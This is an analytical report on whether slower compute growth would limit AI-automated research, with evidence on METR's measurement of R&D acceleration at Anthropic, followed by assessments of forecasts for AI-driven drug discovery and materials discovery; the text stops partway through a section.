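If AI systems could do everything a human AI researcher does, a developer could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers without hiring anyone. Some people expect this to keep progress fast even on fixed hardware, because more and better researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Others expect experiments to become the limit, because most of the new researchers would have to wait for chips to run them on.

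Economists describe this disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labour with compute held fixed, using a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
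| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58.

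Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw compute. As leading models grew, a test at close to full size required more compute, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the results would change little, but if it changed over time, both could be distorted. They warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of full-size experiments constant.

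The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work on large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that a method that looks unimpressive on a small model can be very valuable on a large one, which gives some support to those who expect a bottleneck. But developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

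Even if labour can partly replace compute, progress on fixed hardware could still fade. Each improvement in methods lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the next improvement is harder to find. The outcome depends on *r*, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If labour is all that matters, progress keeps accelerating when *r* is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

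Because research depends on compute as well as labour, *r* must be higher for progress to keep accelerating. Whitfill and colleagues use an *r* of 0.95 for OpenAI and give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. With those values, doubling labour alone yields 0.64 doublings of efficiency, so a burst of progress would gradually slow. With an *r* of 1.9 and the same weight, it would yield 1.27, enough for progress to keep accelerating. Current evidence doesn't rule out either result.

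### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

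The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One year at the new rate therefore equals about two years at the earlier rate. The earlier rate was already high because it covers the period after the acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2024.

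Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests. Including unreleased models raised it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a previous estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The link to messier real-world work is uncertain.

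METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. This is good evidence against a simple rule that progress must follow training compute, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can manage without more compute for experiments.

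Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they probably had more. If AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without a record of its decisions. The company certainly had more chips to allocate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although that includes the cost of serving customers.

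Most of the evidence that could settle how far slower computing growth would slow AI is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which forecasters would most like to know. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding.

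Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. It has since proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Publishing these figures regularly would make it much easier to separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of extra experiments.

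### Training, experiments and running agents

A developer short of compute can protect its largest training runs for a while by cutting other work. If total research compute grew 1.6-fold a year and compute for final training runs kept growing fivefold, the share going to final runs would rise from 9.6%, OpenAI's figure for 2024, to 30% after one year and 94% after two, leaving almost nothing for experiments. A slowdown in computing growth could therefore have no visible effect on the size of new models at first.

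Epoch AI estimates that the number of AI agents the world can run at once grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain much of the difference. An agent produces text one piece at a time, and the speed of a chip's memory often limits how fast it can do this, so a chip with faster memory can run more agents than its arithmetic speed alone suggests. Epoch AI expects growth in the number of agents to slow.

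If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year but chips kept the same advantage, agent capacity would still grow about 2.8-fold a year. After two years, the world could run eight times as many agents, compared with 21 times as many at the recent rate. If the advantage disappeared, it could run only about 2.6 times as many. These figures assume that the model stays the same. The number of agents would be higher if each task needed less computation, and lower if models were larger.

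More agents could partly offset a shortage of experiments. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour gives a rough idea of how much:

log growth in efficiency = 0.95 × (0.33 × log growth in experiment compute + 0.67 × log growth in labour)

| | Growth in efficiency per year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5×, human staff 1.6× | 2.2× | 100% |
| Compute grows 1.6×, human staff 1.6× | 1.6× | 38% |
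| Compute grows 1.6×, AI research labour 2.8× | 2.2× | 53% |

In the last row, AI labour keeps methods improving at the old rate, so progress slows only because there is less physical compute for training. This case is optimistic about agents because it assumes that they do nearly all the research and that labour and compute can substitute for each other moderately easily. If each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, the extra agents add nothing.

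Agents also compete with experiments for chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month, while the company's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold a year, so it can't last long. The company will soon have to decide whether each additional chip is more useful for running agents or for testing the agents' ideas.

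### Timeline forecasts and compute after 2028

Compute after 2028 matters little to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research very soon. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligence arrives in 2027. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A power shortage that reaches the leading developers in 2028 would come too late to affect either path.

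If those forecasts are a few years too early, the error would matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues criticise *AI 2027* and the economic model *GATE* for assuming that training efficiency improves smoothly over time whatever happens to compute. A forecast that makes this assumption and runs past 2028 will show only the milder slowdown in the middle column of the first table.

Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption and get long delays. They use OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assume the 2029–30 growth rate continues after 2030. They project that agents will then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by two years, or by seven if returns to compute diminish as their data weakly suggest.

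Longer construction times could cause such a slowdown even without an absolute shortage. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that longer lead times will slow compute growth. Suppose a company makes each data centre four times as large as the last and waits to see the results before ordering the next. Its compute grows fourfold a year if each data centre takes a year, but only twofold a year if each takes two.

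The delay also depends on how capable AI is when compute growth slows. The table assumes that agents can do day-long software tasks at the end of 2026 and that a month of work is 21 days. It shows when they would manage month-long tasks if compute growth fell to 1.6-fold at the start of 2028. The second row assumes that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic also applies to time horizons.

| Doubling time before 2028 | No slowdown | Methods unaffected | Methods slow in proportion |
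|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | July 2029 | August 2030 | May 2033 |
| 3.5 months | April 2028 | June 2028 | December 2028 |

Slower compute growth delays the milestone by one to four years at the older pace of progress. At the doubled pace, agents make most of the progress they need before compute growth slows, so the delay is two to eight months. Harder milestones would still be delayed longer, because more of the progress they require would have to come after 2028.

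## Judging forecasts of faster drug discovery

Slower growth in computing could delay capable AI by a few months to several years. The delay would affect patients only if better AI leads to better medicines sooner, as several prominent people in AI forecast it will. Drug development is a good test of such forecasts because companies and regulators record how long each stage takes and how many drugs fail.

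### What the forecasters have said

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes the passage. The 5–10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

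Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*. In early 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2038.

Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help, as VentureBeat reported. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) reports that he thought this possible within a decade. That September he made a narrower forecast that within "the next couple of years" discovering a drug could take months instead of years, according to Bloomberg's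 *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). By February 2026 he was predicting that computer simulation could make discovery "1,000 times more efficient" (Fortune, 2026).

Isomorphic's target for starting clinical trials has slipped by a year. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In February 2026, the company was still doing preclinical work and hoped to start trials by the end of 2026.

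Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, gives a much more cautious forecast than DeepMind's chief executive does. It predicts that AI will speed up early research considerably by 2030. But any drug approved by then will already have been in development in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that under current rules, AI's contributions probably won't have led to approved products.

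These forecasts could both be right, because Hassabis's "months" covers only the search for a drug, while Epoch AI is counting approvals. A forecast of "curing all disease" is hard to judge because nobody has said what would count as success.

### From a target to an approved drug

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then adjust it until it is potent, safe and easy for the body to absorb. After tests in cells and animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to try it in people.

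The success rates that forecasters use most come from a 2021 study by two data companies and BIO, the US biotechnology trade group. The study followed about 9,700 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Main purpose | Average time | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in tens of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First real test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
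| Phase 3 | Proof in hundreds or thousands of people | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator checks the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

The times include the gaps between trials and add up to 10.5 years. Epoch AI cites a different study that gives eight years for trials and approval together. Epoch AI also cites failure rates of about half in each phase, which would mean 12.5% of drugs pass all three, compared with 8.7% in BIO's data. Success rates vary even more between diseases. In BIO's study, about 5% of cancer drugs that entered trials were approved, compared with 24% of drugs for blood disorders. So a forecast about one disease should start from that disease's record.

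### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose a drug takes 12 years: five before trials, six in trials and one in review. That is fairly quick by either of the estimates above. If AI cuts the time before trials by 60%, that stage takes two years instead of five, and the whole process takes nine. The table shows how this and other changes would affect a project that starts in January 2028, when powerful AI might exist on Amodei's shorter timeline.

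| Change | Total time | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 2040 |
| Discovery takes 60% less time | 9 years | 2037 |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 7 years | 2035 |
| Discovery takes 60% less time and trials take half as long | 6 years | 2034 |

Even if Hassabis's thousandfold gain applied to everything before the first trial, it would cut the total only from 12 years to 7. Halving the length of trials would save three years, the same as the 60% cut in discovery.

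The 12-year path also leaves out the research that identifies the target. Epoch AI cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new target and the first clinical trial. AI could save far more time in this early research than in designing molecules, but the resulting drugs would still need clinical trials, so most of the benefit would come well after 2030.

### How much higher success rates help

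Multiplying BIO's four rates gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will win approval:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

Raising the phase 1 success rate to 85% and leaving the other rates unchanged gives an overall approval rate of about 13%. The next table adds the average number of trials a company would have to run for each approval.

| Phase 1 rate | Phase 2 rate | Chance of approval | Phase 1 trials per approval | Phase 2 trials per approval |
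|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 29% | 8% | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| 85% | 29% | 13% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| 52% | 40% | 11% | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 85% | 40% | 18% | 5.6 | 4.7 |

A better phase 1 success rate alone does not reduce the number of phase 2 trials per approval. Phase 2 trials cost much more than phase 1 trials, and phase 2 is where most drugs turn out not to work. An improvement in phase 2 is therefore worth more than the overall percentages suggest.

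The best-known evidence on AI-discovered drugs is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded. In phase 2, four out of ten did. The phase 1 rate looks like a real improvement on BIO's 52%, although the comparison is inexact if the two studies treat drugs dropped for commercial reasons differently. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

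This pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe, easily absorbed molecules but no better than people at choosing which proteins to target. Such a molecule can pass phase 1 even if its target has little to do with the disease.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI in both roles. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. Insilico Medicine used software to identify the enzyme TNIK as the target, then used a generative model to propose molecules to block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2025) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the work took about 18 months from target discovery to a molecule ready for formal safety testing. They also report a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

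How much time this saved depends on the comparison. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review, gives three to five years as the industry standard, while an Insilico article, *AI Meets IPF*, gives two and a half to four. Slides from Schrödinger, which sells drug-design software, give four to six years for designing molecules by hand. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that Insilico's time and cost figures are self-reported. It is also unclear how much earlier work such figures leave out. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics of a previous AI project to design molecules that block the enzyme DDR1 objected that its timeline excluded the time spent developing the model.

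*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase 2a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main measure was safety, and 71% of patients on placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 72–83% of those on the drug.

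Lung function was a secondary measure. Patients taking 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. The difference is 118.7 ml. Combining the two published 95% intervals gives a rough margin of error:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

The plausible range for the drug's effect is therefore about −11 to 249 ml, which just includes zero. The group also had only 18 patients and the best result of the three dosing schedules, so some of its advantage is probably luck. These figures don't support summaries that call the improvement over placebo statistically significant.

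Reports of safety differ too. According to *TechBio 3.0*, no patient on the highest dose had a serious adverse event related to treatment. But seven of the 18 patients in that group had a serious adverse event from any cause, compared with three of 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). Both can be true because the first report counts only events that doctors judged the drug to have caused. The difference between such small groups could also easily have arisen by chance. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

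The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Bristol Myers Squibb enrolled about 1,255 people in its 52-week phase 3 trial of admilparant, another IPF drug (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). If Insilico splits its patients into two equal groups, rentosertib's effect will have to be about 1.6 times as large as admilparant's for the trial to detect it equally reliably.

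If recruitment takes 12 to 18 months, the last patient will finish between September 2028 and early 2029. Insilico would then have to prepare an application and get it through review, so approval in China would come in 2030 at the earliest, unless the regulator moves unusually fast. Insilico started looking for a target in about 2019, so the drug would have taken around 11 years to reach approval, even with an 18-month discovery stage. The first phase 3 dose came more than a year after the phase 2a results were published, a gap nearly as long as the whole discovery stage.

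### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval, but it is debatable whether it counts as an AI drug. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals. Drugs that block closely related enzymes called JAKs can cause blood clots and heart problems, so the difficulty was finding a molecule that blocks TYK2 but not JAKs.

Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began working together in 2016. Their main tool, free energy perturbation, simulates how atoms move to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. It relies on physics and doesn't have to learn from thousands of examples, as a generative model does. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes how the team scored 4,000 designs by computer, made 46 of them, and found nine that met its requirements.

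Bristol Myers Squibb had shown that drugs could block TYK2 more selectively by binding to a different part of it, so Nimbus and Schrödinger changed their approach and searched 2.4 million commercially available compounds by computer for ones that would bind there. They had a drug candidate within two years. Takeda, which bought the programme in 2023, gives artificial intelligence much of the credit in an interview with Dermatology Times. But Schrödinger's account is mostly about physical simulation, and the crucial idea of targeting that part of TYK2 came from Bristol Myers Squibb, a competitor.

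The clinical results for zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill, are strong. *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026) reports on two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, that compared the pill with a placebo and with an existing drug, apremilast.

| Result after 16 weeks | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | About 70% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
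| Completely clear skin | 25–33% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| Any adverse event | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event | 3% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, the TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb already sells. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively and for how long each drug blocks its target. This is good evidence that computation can produce a better molecule for a target that people already understand.

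The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026)). Approval would come about 11 years after the project started and more than four years after the successful phase 2 trial. Approval wouldn't refute Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, because Epoch AI had already acknowledged that AI-enabled drugs arguably exist if the term covers older computing methods.

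### Two failures

BenevolentAI, a British company, used AI to choose a target for eczema and to help design an ointment, BEN-2293, meant to treat both the itch and the inflammation. In April 2023 it announced that the drug was safe in a phase 2a trial but reduced neither symptom more than a placebo did. The molecule seems to have behaved as intended, which suggests that the company's theory of the disease was wrong, at least for an ointment.

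The American company Recursion had a more instructive failure with REC-994, an experimental drug for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Software that compared images of diseased cells had selected it from a collection of known compounds. In a 12-month trial with 62 patients, the drug was safe, and there were possible signs on brain scans that lesions were shrinking at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the improvement, and Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025.

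The evidence for rentosertib is now similar to the evidence for REC-994 before the follow-up. Both drugs showed good safety and an encouraging secondary result in one small dose group. By BIO's averages, a drug entering phase 3 has a 53% chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance is probably lower, perhaps 35–45%, because its phase 2 trial was smaller and shorter than most and many earlier IPF drugs have failed.

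### Does the slowest step set the pace?

The main argument against fast forecasts is that speeding up one stage makes the remaining stages a larger share of the total. In the 12-year example, trials and review take 58% of the time at first and 78% after AI shortens discovery. Further gains in discovery then shorten the total by less and less. Researchers still have to recruit patients and, if the disease progresses slowly, follow them for a year or more, however well the drug was designed.

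Biology also keeps producing results that nobody predicted. In the admilparant trial, a 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of lung function but a 120 mg dose did not. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models could predict the shapes of most single proteins but did little better than chance on one realistic test of which small molecules bind to which proteins. Predicting whether a drug will work in a person or harm them is harder still, and data are scarce because each example comes from an expensive trial.

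The best reply from supporters of faster forecasts is that AI could help choose better targets. Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked the target to the disease, as it does for TYK2. If AI could find comparable evidence for many more targets, it would raise the phase 2 success rate, where the gains are largest. Ten trials, four of them successful, are too few to show whether this rate has begun to rise.

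Better drugs could also shorten the trials themselves. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so it takes a lot of evidence to tell them from a placebo. The number of patients needed is proportional to

(variation between patients ÷ size of the drug's effect)²

A drug with twice the effect therefore needs only a quarter of the patients, which makes recruitment easier. But rare or delayed side effects don't become easier to find when a drug works well, so international guidelines for long-term medicines still call for around 1,500 people to have taken a drug before approval, including 100 for a full year.

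Companies could also test many more candidates at once. Each drug would take as long as before, but more would reach patients each year, which is closer to what Amodei means by a century of progress. If ten candidates each have an independent 8% chance of approval, there is a 57% chance that at least one will be approved. But if all ten block the same wrong target, they will all fail. Each candidate also needs its own trial patients, and ten IPF trials the size of admilparant's would need more than 12,000 people with a fairly rare disease.

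The last reply is that governments could change how trials work. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech took their Covid vaccine from first human tests to emergency authorisation in about eight months. They overlapped phases that companies normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. It also helped that infections were common enough for a trial with over 40,000 people to produce a result within months. Trials in IPF or Alzheimer's disease don't have that advantage, but they could still save time by sharing one placebo group among several drugs, or by starting phase 3 before phase 2 has finished.

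The argument about the slowest step is therefore convincing for approvals before 2030 and much weaker for the late 2030s. The ten-year version of Amodei's forecast is possible if powerful AI arrives soon and choosing targets becomes much more reliable. The five-year version would also require far shorter trials, and nothing in the clinical record so far suggests that AI alone will achieve that.

### Compute and electricity

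None of the evidence on these drugs suggests that a shortage of chips or power held them back. Epoch AI discusses specialist data and laboratory experiments as potential bottlenecks for AI in biology. Schrödinger needed large-scale cloud computing for zasocitinib, but probably only a small amount by the standards of AI developers. Even if each of the 4,000 designs had taken 100 chip-hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have scored them all in four hours. At $2.40 per chip-hour, this would have cost about $1 million.

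Compute matters more for forecasts like Amodei's, which depend on general AI systems that don't exist yet. If slower computing growth delays those systems by two years, the drugs they discover will arrive about two years later, because a trial takes just as long whenever it starts. That delay would cancel most of the three years that faster discovery saves in the 12-year example.

Cheap agents could help at other stages too, for example by drafting regulatory documents or finding eligible patients in medical records. A compute shortage would make that work more expensive, but a few thousand agent-hours cost very little compared with a phase 3 trial, so drug companies could afford to outbid most other users.

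### Results to watch for

The FDA's decision on zasocitinib in March 2027 will provide little evidence about generative AI, whether or not the drug is approved. Isomorphic's first trial will provide more evidence about timing, since Hassabis has already missed one target date. Phase 2 results, which will probably arrive around 2029 or later, will be the first to show whether the company's drugs work.

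Phase 2 success rates are the most useful number to follow in the meantime. If AI-discovered drugs succeed 40% of the time, it would take roughly 70 completed trials to distinguish that from the usual 29% with reasonable confidence. A run of successes against new targets would justify moving forecasts for the 2030s towards Amodei's, but an announcement that a company found its molecule in 12 months instead of 18 would not.

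## Judging forecasts of faster materials discovery

Materials discovery could speed up sooner than drug discovery, because a company can sell a new battery material without regulatory approval or patient trials. Better batteries, solar cells or chips might also help AI progress by easing the shortages of power and computing that slow it.

Researchers and companies often use the word "discovery" for four steps that can be decades apart: predicting by computer that a crystal would be stable, making it in a laboratory, showing in tests that it does something useful better than existing materials, and manufacturing it in large quantities at a price customers will pay. AI has multiplied the number of predictions but has had much less effect on the other three steps.

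### How AI predicts stable crystals

A crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. To check this, researchers calculate

distance from the hull = energy of the crystal − energy of the best competing mixture.

The "hull" is the lowest energy that known compounds can reach for each combination of elements. A crystal on or below the existing hull shouldn't break down, at least at absolute zero. A crystal slightly above the hull may still last, as diamond does even though graphite has a lower energy. Researchers measure a crystal's distance from the hull in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

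The standard way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behaviour of a crystal's electrons. DFT is too slow to run on a billion candidates, so Google DeepMind's GNoME uses a neural network to filter them first. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a repeated cycle:

1. Software generates candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals.
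2. The network estimates their energies and discards the unpromising ones.
3. DFT checks the rest.
4. The network trains on the new DFT results before the next round.

The share of the network's selected structures that passed the DFT check rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable by the old hull. Many of them were unstable relative to other new structures, which left 381,000 new crystals on the updated hull. About 48,000 stable crystals were known before, so Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

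The 80% figure measures agreement between two kinds of calculation. Working independently in laboratories, other researchers have made crystals that match 736 of GNoME's structures. These matches show that some predictions are right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates candidate crystals directly, using a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit until they form a plausible crystal. Its developers can also train it further on crystals with known properties, then use it to generate crystals with a particular stiffness or magnetic strength.

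Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* that 75% of MatterGen's structures were stable. They counted a structure as stable if it was up to 100 meV per atom above the hull, and only 3% of the structures were below the hull. GNoME's 381,000 crystals met a much stricter standard, so comparing the two systems' headline figures would be misleading.

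### Are GNoME's crystals new and useful?

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined samples of GNoME's crystals and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. About 42,000 of the 385,000 entries, or 11%, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use. For each of ten entries picked at random, the two chemists found a known crystal with a matching or closely related structure.

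Their main objection is to how GNoME arranges similar elements. In one entry, terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. The two elements are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, forming a variant of a known structure. DFT misses this because it calculates energies at absolute zero, whereas laboratories make crystals at temperatures that favour mixing.

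Later calculations support this objection. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested 23 GNoME entries that contained similar elements and had failed a plausibility test. Rearranging the atoms changed the energy by a median of only 0.1 meV per atom, compared with 36 meV in ten laboratory-made crystals. In 18 of the 23, the arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature. Because the researchers chose suspicious entries, the results don't show how common the problem is across the whole database.

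Other studies make GNoME's crystals look much more original. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) compared them with crystals from 55 sources and found matches for only 3.3%. But the comparison left out crystals in which elements share a position, so it couldn't detect the overlap that Cheetham and Seshadri describe. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that 96% of a public sample used combinations of elements absent from compounds reported since 1980, although 77% had familiar proportions, such as one atom of each of three elements. GNoME's crystals therefore seem to be mostly new combinations of elements in familiar proportions.

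A new combination can still be valuable. GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, a type of material that battery makers need. The researchers selected them by calculation, so they are candidates for testing.

### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is an automated laboratory that tries to make predicted materials in powder form. Language models trained on published research generate up to five recipes for each target material, and another model predicts a suitable heating temperature. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then identifies the product from the pattern. If less than half of the product is the target, an algorithm uses the results of earlier reactions to generate a different recipe.

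In November 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reexamined the X-ray data for these compounds and two more made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which elements mixed at random, instead of the ordered versions the computer had predicted. The automated analysis had also mistaken some mixtures of known compounds for the targets.

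In 2026, A-Lab researchers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an Author Correction to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They said that "new" had meant new to their prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". After checking the data by hand, they confirmed 36 compounds, classed four as inconclusive and removed one that had been in the software's training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57.

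The two groups still disagree about what the laboratory made, in part because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Neither group disputes that the robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days. Only 30% of those recipes produced their target. At 57 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would take about 310 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

### MatterGen's synthesised material

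To test MatterGen, Zeni and colleagues used it to generate candidates for a very stiff material and chose one, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>). They reported making a disordered version whose stiffness was within 20% of the target.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this material was already known. In 1971, chemists had reported a compound with the same structure and slightly different proportions, and it was in the data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. His analysis of the X-ray data puts the sample's composition closer to the 1971 compound than to MatterGen's design. The older compound is also stiffer, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

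Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published suggestions except some iron oxides, so this failure may not be typical. But Zeni and colleagues synthesized only this one suggestion, so their experiment is weak evidence that MatterGen can design better materials on request.

### How often predicted crystals can be made

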